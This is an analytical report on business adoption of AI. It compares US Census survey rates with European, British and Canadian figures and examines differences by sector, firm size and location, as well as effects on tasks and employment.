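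*Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026) describes a telephone survey of 3,503 businesses. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the share using AI had doubled from 16 percent a year earlier. The odds of using AI therefore grew by a factor of 2.5 in one year, more than in any country in the European table. In the ONS series for firms with 10 or more employees, they grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year. The two may differ because the telephone survey includes smaller firms, which could be growing from a lower base. But the telephone survey has only two waves, which is weak evidence of a trend, so the ONS pace is safer to quote.

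The 41 percent figure excludes firms that handle no digitised data. According to the UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026), 86 percent of businesses handle such data. If none of the others use AI, the rate for all businesses is 0.86 × 41, or about 35 percent.

Canada is the most useful comparison for the older American figures. Statistics Canada asked whether firms had used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the last 12 months, and 6.1 percent said yes in the spring of 2024 and 12.2 percent in the spring of 2025. The BTOS, with nearly the same wording, put the United States at 5.7 percent in September 2024 and 9.6 percent in September 2025. The Canadian rates ought to be somewhat higher because a 12-month question also counts occasional users. The similar results from similar questions in neighboring economies hint that question wording may explain part of the much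 larger gap between the United States and northern Europe.

### Putting the American rate on a European footing

The headline US and European figures are not directly comparable because the BTOS covers employer businesses of every size, while Eurostat's main rate covers only those with 10 or more employees. In Spain, the 2026 rate was 33.6 percent for businesses with at least 10 employees and 21.4 percent for smaller ones.

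The American rate for firms with 10 or more employees can be recomputed by taking the average use rate of each size class from Willison's chart and weighting it by the class's share of all employer firms. The shares for the three largest classes are the ones used earlier for employment weighting. The other two are rough figures based on the Census Bureau's counts of firms.

| Employees | Share of all US employer firms | Firms using AI, autumn 2026 | Share × rate |
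|---|---|---|---|
| 10–19 | 10% | 22.1% | 2.21 |
| 20–49 | 7% | 23.8% | 1.67 |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 27.9% | 0.73 |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 33.5% | 0.50 |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 40.7% | 0.37 |
| All with 10 or more | 22% | 24.9% | 5.47 |

The result is about 25 percent (5.47 ÷ 0.22). The shares are rough, but the result would stay between 24 and 26 percent if firms with 10 to 49 employees made up anywhere from 12 to 25 percent of all firms.

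Leaving out the smallest firms raises the American rate by less than 2 points, from 23.3 to 24.9 percent, a much smaller change than in Spain. The American rate changes little because firms with one to four employees report using AI slightly more often (23.3 percent) than firms with 10 to 19 do (22.1 percent).

The dates also have to match, and European agencies usually collect their answers in the first half of the year. The American rate for firms of all sizes averaged about 20 percent between late January and mid-July 2026. Adding the same gap of just under 2 points gives between 21 and 22 percent for firms with 10 or more employees. The comparable rate was 37 percent in Germany, 33.6 percent in Spain and probably around 30 percent in the EU as a whole. On these numbers, American firms are well behind the European average and only a little ahead of Latvian firms.

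The 2025 comparison shows a similar pattern. The American series on AI use in any business function started in November 2025, when the rate would have been about 19 percent for firms with 10 or more employees. European firms had reached 20 percent that spring.

That would be a strange result for the country where most of the leading AI companies are based, and there are good reasons to doubt it. These differences between the surveys remain after the size adjustment:

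- The Census Bureau asks one question about AI, while European agencies ask about each technology separately.
- The American question covers the last two weeks, while the European one covers current use, which a firm can take to include a tool it opens once a month.
- The BTOS includes finance, education and health care. Spain's tables from the European survey leave them out. American finance firms use AI far more than average (33.9 percent against 19.8 in the spring of 2026), so excluding them would lower the American rate, though only by about 0.7 points if finance accounts for one firm in 20.
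- Nonresponse bias could move the American rate by several points in either direction.

The first two differences push the American rate down relative to the European one and are probably the largest. The Census Bureau's first AI supplement allows a rough correction, since listing technologies and asking about a six-month period together multiplied the odds of a yes by about 1.8. Applying this correction to the American rate of 21 to 22 percent gives about 33 percent, which is level with the EU or slightly ahead.

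Other corrections put the United States further ahead. Bick and colleagues scale up the old American series by a European ratio and get 45 percent for October 2025. Another approach uses Yotzov and colleagues' survey of executives, which asked the same questions in each country. In that survey the American rate was 78 percent and the German rate 65 percent, so the odds of a firm using AI were 1.9 times as high in the United States. If the same odds ratio held for official statistics, Germany's 37 percent would imply an American rate of about 53 percent.

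| How the American rate is adjusted | US rate, 10 or more employees (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Size cutoff only, spring 2026 | 21–22% |
| Plus the effect of a list and a longer period | 33% |
| European ratio of listed use to production use, October 2025 | 45% |
| American executives' lead over German ones, applied to Germany's 2026 rate | 53% |

None of these adjustments is solid. The 33 percent figure may be too high, because it uses an effect that the Bureau measured two years earlier with a list of 18 technologies, and Eurostat's list is shorter. The 45 percent figure is based on an assumed European split between production and office use, and it isn't specific to firms with 10 or more employees. The 53 percent figure depends on American and German panels that different institutions recruited in different ways, and on the assumption that an employment-weighted gap also holds for a firm-weighted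 rate.

But these estimates all put the United States higher relative to the EU than the official rates do. The two based on direct transatlantic comparisons put it far above the EU average, and the most cautious one puts it about level. American firms probably use AI at least as much as European firms on average and less than Danish ones. The official rates make the United States look behind mostly because the two questionnaires differ.

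In late December 2025, the ONS rate for British firms of all sizes was 25 percent, and the BTOS rate for American firms was about 18 percent. The list correction raises the American rate to 28 percent, slightly above the British one. The rate among executives was also higher in the United States, at 78 percent against 71 percent in Britain.

### Why similar economies report such different rates

European countries are supposed to use the same questionnaire, yet adoption in Denmark and Germany, two rich neighbors, differed by 22 percentage points in 2026. Part of the reason is that when adoption is growing quickly, a short delay produces a large gap. The odds that a Danish firm uses AI have doubled each year since 2023. If that growth was smooth, Denmark passed Germany's 2026 rate of 37 percent around late 2024, which puts Germany about 15 months behind. Latvia, at 18.5 percent, is about two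 and a half years behind Denmark. A 15-month lag between two countries in taking up a technology is not long, and it doesn't take a deep difference between their economies to cause it.

Neither the mix of firm sizes nor the mix of industries explains much of the delay, although large firms and technology companies use AI more everywhere. In *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, a paper for the European association of chambers of commerce, Colajanni (2026) finds that small and medium-sized firms trail large ones in every country the paper covers.

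Differences in firm size and industry cannot fully explain why Latvia's rate is lower than Norway's or Finland's. Latvia's rate is 15.3 percent for small firms, 28.8 percent for medium ones and 62.9 percent for large ones. Its overall rate of 18.5 percent is consistent with about 82 percent of firms being small, 16 percent medium and 2 percent large. Doubling the shares of medium and large firms would raise the overall rate only to about 21.5 percent. In Norway, about four in ten small firms use AI, a higher rate than among Latvia's medium-sized firms. The lowest rate that Finland's statistics office reports for any sector in 2026 is 32 percent, for construction, so Finland's overall rate would exceed Latvia's with any mix of these sectors.

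How digital a country's firms already were seems a better explanation, though it does not fit Spain. In 2026, 85 percent of Finnish firms paid for cloud services and 59 percent had software for managing customer relationships, compared with 50 and 20 percent in Latvia. A firm that already keeps its documents and customer records online can add AI to them with much less work. But only 39.4 percent of Spanish firms pay for cloud services, fewer than in Latvia, and 33.6 percent use AI, almost twice the Latvian share. Many of the new uses need only a browser, so older digital investment may matter less than it did for earlier kinds of AI.

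People's own habits may matter more. In Norway, 69 percent of those aged 16 to 79 had used generative AI in the three months before the 2026 survey, up from 54 percent a year earlier, and a section head at the statistics office said that Norwegians' use was the highest in Europe in 2025. The survey covers households and asks different questions from the business survey, so their lead suggests that Norway's high business rate is not just a result of how firms there read the form. Causation could run in either direction, since employees may bring chatbots from home or pick them up at work. Denmark and Finland lead even though Danish and Finnish have few speakers, which is evidence against the theory that some countries started slowly because chatbots work best in English and other widely spoken languages.

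High wages probably help too. A subscription that saves each employee an hour a month is worth several times more in Copenhagen than in Bucharest but costs about the same. Wage differences fit the ranking at the top and bottom of the EU, but they can't explain why Spain, a somewhat poorer country than Italy, was at about 34 percent a year after Italy was at 16 percent. A year's growth at the usual pace would take Italy only to between 24 and 28 percent.

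Differences in measurement explain another part of the gaps between countries, even when the questionnaire is the same. The effect of timing is the easiest to quantify. A country whose rate is rising by 11 to 17 points a year gains about 1 to 1.4 points a month, so two agencies that collect answers four months apart would report rates 4 to 6 points apart even if adoption in their countries were identical. Spain's 33.6 percent refers to the first quarter and Finland's 55 percent to the spring. Timing alone could produce the 3.4-point gap between Spain and Germany, but the gap between Finland and Spain is far too large for that.

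Agencies also have to translate and explain the questions. Tilastokeskus shows respondents a definition that covers systems that use data to produce forecasts, recommendations or decisions, with examples from chatbots to warehouse robots. It warns that the figures are somewhat uncertain because the concept is difficult. One firm can count the suggestions in its ordering software as "recommendations" while another ignores them, and nobody has measured whether Finns and Germans differ in this. Finland also adopted a new industry classification for the 2026 results, which affects comparisons of its sectors with earlier years.

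Britain best shows how much measurement alone can change a rate. Different government surveys there, conducted in roughly the same winter and spring, produced rates of 25 percent, 32 percent and, after adjustment, about 35 percent. Some of the 10-point gap between the highest and lowest may be growth over those months. A gap of that size between two countries with different questionnaires could easily be an effect of the surveys. Denmark's 40-point lead over Latvia is too large to be explained that way, and both countries used the same questionnaire.

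## Which sectors, firm sizes and places use AI most

AI use varies nearly as much between American industries as it does between Denmark and Latvia. In the two weeks to June 28, 2026, 43.7 percent of firms in the information sector (software, telecommunications, media and data hosting) reported using AI. Fewer than 10 percent of construction firms reported using it the previous winter.

### Sectors

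The upper rows of the table below come from *The New AI Divide*, in which the office-rental company WeWork compares BTOS releases from January and July 2026. The retail figure comes from the Census Bureau. For the sectors below retail, *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna, 2026), a Minneapolis Fed article, gives rates from the second AI supplement.

| Sector | Share of US firms using AI | When |
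|---|---|---|
| Information | 43.7% | Late June 2026 |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 37.6% | Same |
| Finance and insurance | 36.0% | Same |
| Real estate | 29.0% | Same |
| Health care and social assistance | 24.7% | Same |
| All sectors | 21.7% | Same |
| Retail trade | about 14% | April 2026 |
| Manufacturing | about 12% | Winter 2025–26 |
| Construction, transportation, hotels and restaurants, agriculture other than farms | under 10% | Winter 2025–26 |

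The bottom rows use older data, and AI use in those sectors had probably risen a few points by June. Sector rates from a single survey have standard errors of about 1 to 3 percentage points, according to EIG, a think tank, so the order of professional services and finance could easily reverse from one survey to the next. All rows exclude firms that work in several sectors.

Census summaries often print an industry code after a sector's name, as Bonney and colleagues do with "Information (51)" and "Finance (52)". The code for professional services is 54. Reading 52 as a percentage would overstate the finance sector's AI use rate by 16 points.

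The categories are broad: professional services, for example, include lawyers, engineers, advertising agencies and computer consultants. Allen points out that health care looks less advanced than it might because drug companies count as manufacturers and life-science research firms as professional services. Kent Applied found that, within health care and social assistance, nursing and residential care facilities use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care.

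Manufacturing ranks low when surveys count firms rather than workers. About 40 percent of manufacturing workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, close to the share of all workers, based on growth figures that Allen reports for the Real-Time Population Survey. Only about 12 percent of manufacturing firms said they used AI. Most manufacturers are small workshops, but much of the workforce is at large companies, whose engineers, buyers and office staff have many uses for a chatbot. Both measures are high in finance and professional services, where 62 to 63 percent of workers used generative AI.

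Manufacturing and information used to be the sectors that used AI most. In the 2018 ABS, which covered 2017, McElheran and colleagues found that each had a rate of roughly 12 percent. AI at that time included self-driving carts and cameras that inspect parts, which are suited to factories. Most of the AI that firms have adopted since then handles text, images and code.

Sectors rank nearly the same way in Europe. According to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, more than 60 percent of information and communication firms used AI in 2025, as did 40 percent of professional and scientific firms and 34 percent of electricity and utility companies. In construction, transport, and hotels and restaurants, generally fewer than 12 percent did. Part of the European information sector's large apparent lead over the American one arises because Europe counts computer consultants as information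 and communication firms, while the United States counts them under professional services.

### Firm size and the J-shape

Among American firms, AI use first falls and then rises with size. In the average of six surveys that Willison charted to October 4, 2026, 23.3 percent of firms with one to four employees used AI, compared with 21.1 percent of firms with five to nine. The rate then climbs, passing that of the smallest firms at 20 to 49 employees (23.8 percent) and reaching 40.7 percent at 250 or more. Bonney and colleagues call this pattern a J-shape.

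The 2.2-point dip is small but probably real. The six surveys have about 120,000 replies in total, most of them from small firms, so the sampling error should be well under a point. WeWork reports that adoption rises with each step up in firm size, but it relied on one two-week survey.

One likely reason for the dip is firm age. The smallest firms include many new ones, and young firms use AI more. Allen cites research by Dinlersoz, Dogan and Zolas, who found a sudden jump in the formation of AI-related businesses in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. Another likely reason is that the owner of a three-person firm usually fills in the form herself, and she knows if she drafts her quotes with a chatbot. The owner of an eight-person firm may not know that a clerk uses one, or may think of it as the clerk's own habit.

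The mix of industries could also matter. Many of the smallest firms are consultants, accountants and estate agents, while a restaurant needs more than four people to operate. If 10 in every 100 firms in a size class were professional firms with a 38 percent rate instead of restaurants with a 10 percent rate, the class's rate would be 2.8 points higher, which is more than the whole dip. Nobody has published an analysis that separates these explanations for the current data, though the Census Bureau has the information to do one.

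AI use is especially high among large firms in the sectors that use it most. In the winter of 2025-26, Bonney and colleagues found that 50 to 60 percent of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used AI, or 60 to 70 percent when weighted by employment. Those figures pool six panels, and single surveys are much less reliable for such small groups. Only about 440 firms with 250 or more employees reply in each survey, across all sectors. If 25 of them are in finance, the standard error of their rate is about 10 points, so a 10-point change between surveys is weak evidence of a real change. WeWork nevertheless treats changes of that size as evidence that bigger companies aren't always ahead. It reports that use among finance firms with 250 or more employees fell by 10.2 points between its two releases, to 42.2 percent, while use among those with 100 to 249 rose by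 10.9 points.

In Europe, the size gap looks steeper. The table compares the American averages with Latvia's official rates for 2026, using Eurostat's size classes.

| Employees | United States | Latvia |
|---|---|---|
| 10–49 | about 23% | 15.3% |
| 50–249 | about 30% | 28.8% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% | 62.9% |

Large Latvian firms are probably not far ahead of large American ones in AI. The European list of technologies should raise the measured rate of AI use more for large firms than for small ones, because a large firm is likely to use at least one of them somewhere. The American survey therefore probably understates how much AI use rises with firm size.

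Most European countries' figures can't show a J-shape because they only cover firms with at least 10 employees. Spain also surveys firms with fewer than 10, and their AI use is 12 percentage points below that of larger firms, compared with a gap of about 2 points in the United States. The relatively high AI use among tiny American firms may be specific to the United States, or it may result from how the US questionnaire is designed.

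### How concentrated AI use is among large employers

Firms with 250 or more employees account for 22.9 of the 34.2 percentage points in the employment-weighted rate calculated earlier for autumn 2026, so they employ 67 percent of the workers in AI-using firms.

| Employees | Share of AI-using firms | Share of workers in AI-using firms | Share of all workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 93.1% | 17.5% | 26.6% |
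| 50–99 | 3.1% | 6.2% | 7.6% |
| 100–249 | 2.2% | 9.5% | 9.7% |
| 250 or more | 1.6% | 66.8% | 56.2% |

Large firms make up 1.6 percent of the firms that use AI but employ two thirds of the people who work in such firms. Most of this concentration reflects large firms' share of all employment. If every size class used AI at the same rate, large firms would still have 56 percent of those workers, because they have 56 percent of all workers. Their higher rate of AI use adds the other 11 points.

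The result hardly depends on which survey measures the level of AI use correctly. Executives' answers to the Atlanta Fed survey imply rates of roughly 91 percent for large firms and 61 percent for the rest, far above the Census figures. Those rates give a share of 66 percent, because the ratio between the two rates is about the same as in the Census data.

The true share is probably somewhat higher than 67 percent, because the biggest employers use AI more than the average for their size class. Bonney and colleagues weighted each reply by the firm's number of employees and got a rate of 32 percent for the winter of 2025-26, compared with about 25 percent when calculated from the four size classes.

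That 32 percent implies that large firms had between 64 and 77 percent of the workers in AI-using firms. Smaller firms have 43.8 percent of jobs. Their AI use rate that winter was at least 17 percent, the rate for firms with fewer than 20 employees, and at most about 26 percent, the job-weighted average they reached the following autumn. They therefore contributed between 7.4 and 11.4 of the 32 points, and large firms contributed the rest.

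### Young firms

McElheran and colleagues linked the 2018 ABS to records of firms' ages and found that younger firms were more likely to use AI than older firms of similar size in similar industries. Among about 75,000 startups no more than five years old, AI use was more common in those with venture capital, recent new products or processes, and strategies aimed at growth. Founders who used AI tended to be younger, better educated and more experienced, and were less likely to have started a business for flexible hours or a better family life.

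Startups that used AI also grew revenue faster, and the link weakened but remained when McElheran and colleagues accounted for the usual signs of a high-growth company. They note that their data can't establish cause. An ambitious founder might adopt AI and also grow the company faster for other reasons.

The link between younger firms and AI use has continued with newer technology. Bonney and colleagues found it in the BTOS in 2024, and Yotzov and colleagues found it in a survey of executives in four countries.

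### States and cities

Before chatbots became widely used, AI use by startups was concentrated in a few places. McElheran and colleagues found high rates in Silicon Valley and the San Francisco Bay Area, but also around Nashville, San Antonio, Las Vegas, New Orleans, San Diego and Tampa. When they weighted firms by employment, Riverside, Louisville, Columbus, Austin and Atlanta also stood out. The lists differ because one large employer that uses AI can raise a city's weighted rate even if most firms there don't use it.

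In the first months of the BTOS questions, Colorado had the highest rate of AI use at 7.4 percent, followed by the District of Columbia at 7.2 percent, and Mississippi had the lowest at 1.7 percent, according to Fortune (2024). Two years later, Colorado was still first at 23.2 percent, ahead of Arizona and the District of Columbia, and West Virginia was last at 10.8 percent, according to Voronoi's *Mapped AI Usage by US Businesses in 2026*.

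Other rankings from the same survey look quite different. LendingTree, an online loan marketplace, ranks Delaware first at 33.5 percent and Vermont last at 9.3 percent. Both are small states, which have few replies. A state with 0.5 percent of the country's firms has about 100 replies in each survey, so a rate near 20 percent has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Small states will therefore often rank at the top or bottom because of an unusual batch of replies. Colorado's lead is more believable because it has lasted.

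Most states have similar rates of AI use, near the middle of the range. Minnesota's rate was 20 percent in early 2026. In the AI supplement, North Carolina's was 18.9 percent, compared with 17.9 percent for the country. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* finds that the highest and lowest state rates in the Southeast differ by only a few percentage points.

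City figures need the same caution. Phoenix had the highest rate of the 25 largest metropolitan areas in WeWork's January release, 30.1 percent, but fell to 21.5 percent in July. Tampa rose by 14.9 points to 32.0 percent, the highest of the 25. For an area with 1 percent of the country's firms, the difference between two surveys has a standard error of at least 4 points, so chance alone should produce about one change as large as Phoenix's among 25 cities. Chance is a less likely explanation for Tampa's rise, but that rise is the largest of 25 changes, and one of the two surveys covered the two weeks that ended on December 28, which is not a normal time for most businesses. New York (17.9 percent) and Los Angeles (19.7 percent) were both below the national rate.

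AI use may differ more between urban and rural areas than between states. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* reports average AI usage of 32.9 percent in metropolitan counties and 16.2 percent in rural ones. These figures don't measure use by firms, so they can't be compared directly with the BTOS.

### Whether the gaps are widening

Most gaps have grown in percentage points since 2023, but few have grown as ratios.

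| Comparison | Period | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sector and all firms, old wording | Autumn 2023 to 2025 | 9.9 to 14 | 3.5 to 2.6 |
| Firms with 250+ and with under 20 employees, new wording | Winter 2025–26 to autumn 2026 | 13 to 18 | 1.8 to 1.8 |
| Health care and all firms, new wording | Winter 2025–26 to autumn 2026 | 2.9 to 1.8 | 1.2 to 1.1 |
| Highest and lowest state, across the change of wording | Winter 2023–24 to early 2026 | 5.7 to 12.4 | 4.4 to 2.1 |

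The first row starts with the 2023 figures in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services*, which reports that 13.8 percent of information firms used AI, against 3.9 percent of all firms. TechTarget, a technology publisher, reports 23.2 percent for the sector in 2025, when the national rate was about 9 percent. AI use rose by more percentage points among information firms, but it grew proportionally faster among other firms, which started from a lower base. When adoption follows an S-curve, the gap in points normally widens early on, even if the group behind is following the same path a year or two later.

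The last row is the weakest. The new wording alone shrank ratios. From Allen's figures, the rate in professional services was 4.8 times the rate in manufacturing just before the change and 2.7 times just after it, though no industry had caught up with another in those few weeks. Part of the fall in the ratio between states must come from the same effect. Chance also exaggerates the gap between the highest and lowest of 50 estimates, particularly when the rates are small.

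The ratio between large and small firms' rates of AI use has held steady when measured with the same question wording. From December 2025 to May 2026, the Census Bureau found significant growth in AI use only among firms with at least 20 employees. Use among small firms then rose over the summer, and by autumn both groups' rates were about a third higher than in the winter.

AI use has spread beyond the largest employers since 2017. That year, the rate of AI use with firms weighted by number of employees was just over three times the rate with all firms counted equally. By the winter of 2025-26, it was 1.8 times as high.

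### Whether AI favors large firms or helps small ones compete

Theory doesn't settle whether large firms have the advantage in adopting AI. Large established companies gain from economies of scale and usually already have the organization that new technology needs, but changing how they work costs them more than it costs a newcomer (McElheran, 2025). Allen thinks adoption rates alone can't show whether the gains go mainly to the largest firms or whether AI is narrowing the gap between large and small firms.

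A yes-or-no question favors large firms because they have more workers who might use AI. Suppose every worker in the country had the same 1 percent chance of using AI in a way their employer would report. About 3 percent of three-person firms would then answer yes, and about 95 percent of 300-person firms. The actual rates are 23 and 41 percent. This model isn't realistic, because firms don't adopt AI by independent chance and respondents at large firms miss a lot of AI use. But it shows that a higher rate at large firms is weak evidence that AI suits them better.

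The case for large firms rests more on how intensively they use AI and how many people they employ. McElheran and colleagues found that very large firms used AI more often and more intensively in 2017, and two thirds of the workers in AI-using firms are at large employers. A tool that raises output by 1 percent adds more to the economy at a company with 50,000 staff than across a thousand shops.

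There is also evidence of the friction that McElheran describes. WeWork reports that in January, 39.2 percent of firms with 100 to 249 employees expected to be using AI by July, but only 30.5 percent were using it in July. That 8.7-point shortfall is too large to be sampling error, and firms of all sizes together fell short by only 0.7 points. A later draft of McElheran's paper (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which followed American manufacturers between 2017 and 2021, found that productivity fell at first after they deployed AI and later recovered. Young firms fared better than old ones. These manufacturers used industrial systems from before ChatGPT, so the losses may be smaller for a firm that only buys chatbot subscriptions.

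The case that AI helps small firms is strongest on access. In the Atlanta Fed's survey, according to Allen, firms of every size class except the largest use language models at similar rates. Businesses with three people are now about as likely to report using AI as those with 30, which would have been surprising for most earlier business software. Evidence that these small users are taking customers from larger rivals is still missing. Showing that would require tracking the sales of small firms with and without AI for several years, and the current BTOS question is only a year old.

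If any group is at a disadvantage, the rates suggest it is firms with 5 to 19 employees. They report less AI use than both smaller and larger firms, and their use barely grew between December 2025 and May 2026. Many are restaurants, shops and building contractors. Among firms of all sizes that don't plan to use AI, about six in ten say it doesn't apply to their business.

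## How deeply adopting firms use AI

In its second AI supplement, in the winter of 2025-26, the Census Bureau asked about AI use at three levels: the firm as a whole, its business functions (such as marketing or accounting), and its workers' tasks (such as writing an email). The table draws on the results in Bonney and colleagues and on the survey form, the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025).

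| Layer | What the Bureau asked | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | Whether the business used AI in any function in the last two weeks | 18% of firms did (32% weighted by employment) |
| Functions | Whether it used AI in each of 15 functions in the last six months | 57% of users did so in three or fewer |
| Worker tasks | Whether employees used AI to assist with work tasks in the last six months, and which tasks generative AI helped with | Employees did at 23% of firms (41% weighted by employment) |

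### Functions, tasks and investment

AI-using firms most commonly use AI in sales and marketing (52 percent), followed by strategy and business development (45 percent) and information technology (41 percent). Production, distribution and purchasing are among the least common functions.

Adding up the shares of firms that use AI in each business function gives the average number of functions per firm. LendingTree's *Big Companies Are Racing Ahead on AI — but Few Are Cutting Jobs* gives the shares for all 15 functions among firms that expect to use AI in the next six months, and they add up to 5.1 functions per firm. Current use is about a sixth lower than planned use in the three leading functions, so current users probably average a little over four. If the 57 percent that use AI in three or fewer functions average two, the other 43 percent must average about seven. A large minority of adopters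 seem to use AI across much of the business.

Counting the business functions in which firms use AI makes their use look deeper than it is, because most AI-using firms are tiny. In a three-person firm, one owner with one chatbot can cover marketing, strategy and IT in an afternoon, which is probably why strategy ranks so high. In a company with 5,000 staff, a single team using AI in purchasing is enough for the company to report using it for that function. The count measures the variety of uses but is a poor guide to their volume.

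Workers' tasks are mostly clerical. Among firms whose employees use generative AI, 85 percent use it for writing or editing, half for finding information or technical help, and just under half for analyzing or summarizing documents. About 13 percent use it for coding. Bonney and colleagues found that 65 percent of firms limit use to three or fewer tasks, from a list of nine named tasks plus "other". (The coding figure is low because few firms write software. It doesn't mean that coding is a small share of all AI use, since one software company may use more AI than a thousand shops that polish their emails with it.)

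Few adopters have put much effort into AI. According to Tabarrok, 64 percent changed nothing about their business to use it. About 15 percent trained their staff, another 15 percent developed new workflows, and just over 1 percent hired anyone with AI skills. Bonney and colleagues call such changes operational investment. The Bureau didn't ask what they cost, but its Annual Integrated Economic Survey is due to include a question on AI spending in its 2025 round. As of mid-2026 the Bureau had published only that survey's 2023 data, so the answers may not be available for some time.

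Other official surveys also find shallow use. In Britain, the ONS reported the shares of firms with 10 or more employees that used each of six kinds of AI in June 2026. Language models were the most common at 18 percent, followed by visual content creation at 16 percent. The six shares sum to 56 percentage points, and about 35 percent of these firms used any AI, so the average adopter used about 1.6 kinds. The ONS interprets its counts as a sign that AI has transformed few adopters so far. American data from before chatbots suggest similarly shallow use. The Census Bureau (2025) found that 58 percent of the AI users in the 2023 ABS, which covered 2020 to 2022, considered AI only "somewhat important" to their processes or methods.

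Companies that buy AI for their whole staff differ from the typical adopter in the BTOS, which is a small business that has not bought such a product. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, which OpenAI sells to organizations. (All five authors are affiliated with OpenAI.) Their sample of workers six months after adoption covers more than 1,500 organizations and 17 million messages. Workers across job functions and levels of seniority use the product, and early-career workers use it especially intensively. But among American public companies, the buyers tend to be larger, more valuable and more research-intensive, and even the organizations that buy it differ widely in how fast and how broadly they take up AI.

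### Worker use without firm adoption

Workers used AI at 23 percent of firms, while 18 percent of firms used it in a business function. This is partly because the question on workers covers a longer period. But Bonney and colleagues also find firms where workers use AI for their tasks although the firm hasn't adopted it (bottom-up diffusion), and firms that have adopted AI without any use by workers (top-down diffusion).

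The second case can arise because a website chatbot that answers customers, or a camera that inspects parts, can run without assisting any employee. The Bureau also worded the question in terms of "employees", so an owner who is the only AI user in the business could reasonably answer no.

Subtracting the 18 percent of firms that have adopted AI from the 23 percent with worker use doesn't give the share with worker use alone, because some firms may have adopted AI without worker use. If, hypothetically, 3 percent of all firms were in that group, 15 percent would have both adoption and worker use, 8 percent would have worker use alone, and 26 percent would have at least one. The two published rates alone would allow that last share to be anywhere from 23 to 41 percent.

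The answers from bottom-up firms show how respondents read the main question. The Bureau asked about employees' use of AI for tasks "that support business functions", so a literal reader who answers yes for the workers should also answer yes for the function. Respondents who answer yes only for the workers evidently take "this business uses AI" to mean that the business has decided to use it. Goldschlag makes the same distinction between formal use, which a firm builds into its production process, and informal use, which workers take up ad hoc.

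A yes-or-no adoption rate mixes the two kinds of use, so it can mislead about both the level and growth of AI use. Suppose ten people in a 40-person firm use their own chatbot accounts, and the owner answers no. When the owner buys those ten people a subscription, the answer becomes yes, although nobody uses AI more than before. If the other 30 then start using it every day, use quadruples but the answer stays yes. Some of the recent rise in the BTOS rate may be firms formalizing what their workers already did, and the rate may not capture the much larger change inside adopting firms at all.

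Even the question about employees misses a lot of AI use. Firms where employees used AI employed 41 percent of workers, no more than the share of workers who said they personally used generative AI for their jobs. Both figures could be accurate only if nearly everyone at those firms used AI and nearly nobody elsewhere did.

Informal use may also matter less to the business. Arntz, Baum and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Low Barriers, High Stakes* that informal use can be widespread while productivity effects stay limited, when investment and organization lag.

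### Effects on tasks

Economists say that AI augments a task when it helps an employee do it, and replaces or automates the task when it does it in the employee's place. Bonney and colleagues report that 66 percent of firms that use AI use it only to augment tasks. According to their poster on the paper, 91 percent use it to augment tasks, including firms that also use it to replace tasks or create new ones.

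LendingTree and Tabarrok report much lower figures from the same survey. Among AI-using firms, 43.7 percent augmented tasks, 10.1 percent replaced them and 10.6 percent introduced new ones. The two sets of figures can't share a denominator, because if 66 percent of a group only augment tasks, at least 66 percent of it must augment them.

The form offers a likely explanation. Respondents could tick any of the three effects or choose "none of the above". If the 91 percent leaves out the firms that chose "none", then 43.7 percent of all users is 91 percent of the firms that reported an effect, and those firms make up 48 percent of users. For every 100 AI-using firms, the answers then break down like this:

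| Effect on employees' tasks | Firms out of 100 |
|---|---|
| AI only augmented tasks | 32 |
| AI augmented tasks and also replaced or created some | 12 |
| AI replaced or created tasks without augmenting any | 4 |
| None of these | 52 |

About half of the users reported no effect on anyone's tasks, so "most users only augment" is true only of the other half. The 52 may include firms that weren't sure they used AI, because the form's instructions let a firm skip these questions if it answered no for the functions but don't cover firms that answered "don't know".

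The first supplement, two years earlier, seems to show far more replacement. *The Impact of AI on the Workforce*, by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, reports that 26.6 percent of AI-using firms had used AI to perform tasks previously done by workers.

| | Winter 2023-24 | Winter 2025-26 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-using firms where AI replaced employee tasks | 26.6% | 10.1% |
| Of those: a small number of tasks | 84.6% | 71% |
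| Of those: a moderate number | 13.0% | 22% |
| Of those: a large number | 2.4% | 7.1% |
| AI-using firms where AI replaced a large number of tasks | 0.6% | 0.7% |

The fall from 26.6 to 10.1 percent probably reflects changes in the question and in the group of AI users, rather than firms taking tasks back from AI. The first supplement asked about replacement in a separate question, with yes, no and don't know as answers. In the second, replacement was one box in a list, and people tend to tick fewer boxes than they would say yes to if asked about each item separately. In 2023-24, the group of users consisted of the roughly 5 percent of firms that used AI in producing goods and services. Two years later, it also included every firm that used AI in its back office.

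Tabarrok concludes from the rows on the number of tasks that AI is replacing more tasks at the firms where it replaces any. That may be right, but the new question format could produce the same pattern. A firm that had given AI one small task would probably say yes to a direct question but leave a box blank, so the firms that still report replacement would be those with more of it. The last row avoids this problem by counting all AI-using firms, and the share of them with a large number of replaced tasks has hardly changed. The share of all American firms with that many replaced tasks has risen about fourfold, from roughly 0.03 to 0.13 percent, almost entirely because more firms use AI.

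### Effects on headcount

In both supplements, the Bureau asked in almost identical words how the use of AI in the last six months had affected the business's total employment.

| Answer, among AI-using firms | Winter 2023-24 | Winter 2025-26 |
|---|---|---|
| Increased | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Decreased | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| Did not change | 94.6% | 95.7% |

These percentages cover only firms that use AI, a detail summaries often omit. The 2 percent of AI users that reported a decrease in employment make up about 0.36 percent of all employer firms, or about 21,000 businesses. About 24,000 reported an increase. In 2023-24, about 0.13 percent of all firms reported a decrease, so AI-related job cuts have become nearly three times as common among American firms but slightly less common among AI users. The survey's wider wording accounts for some of the growth among all firms.

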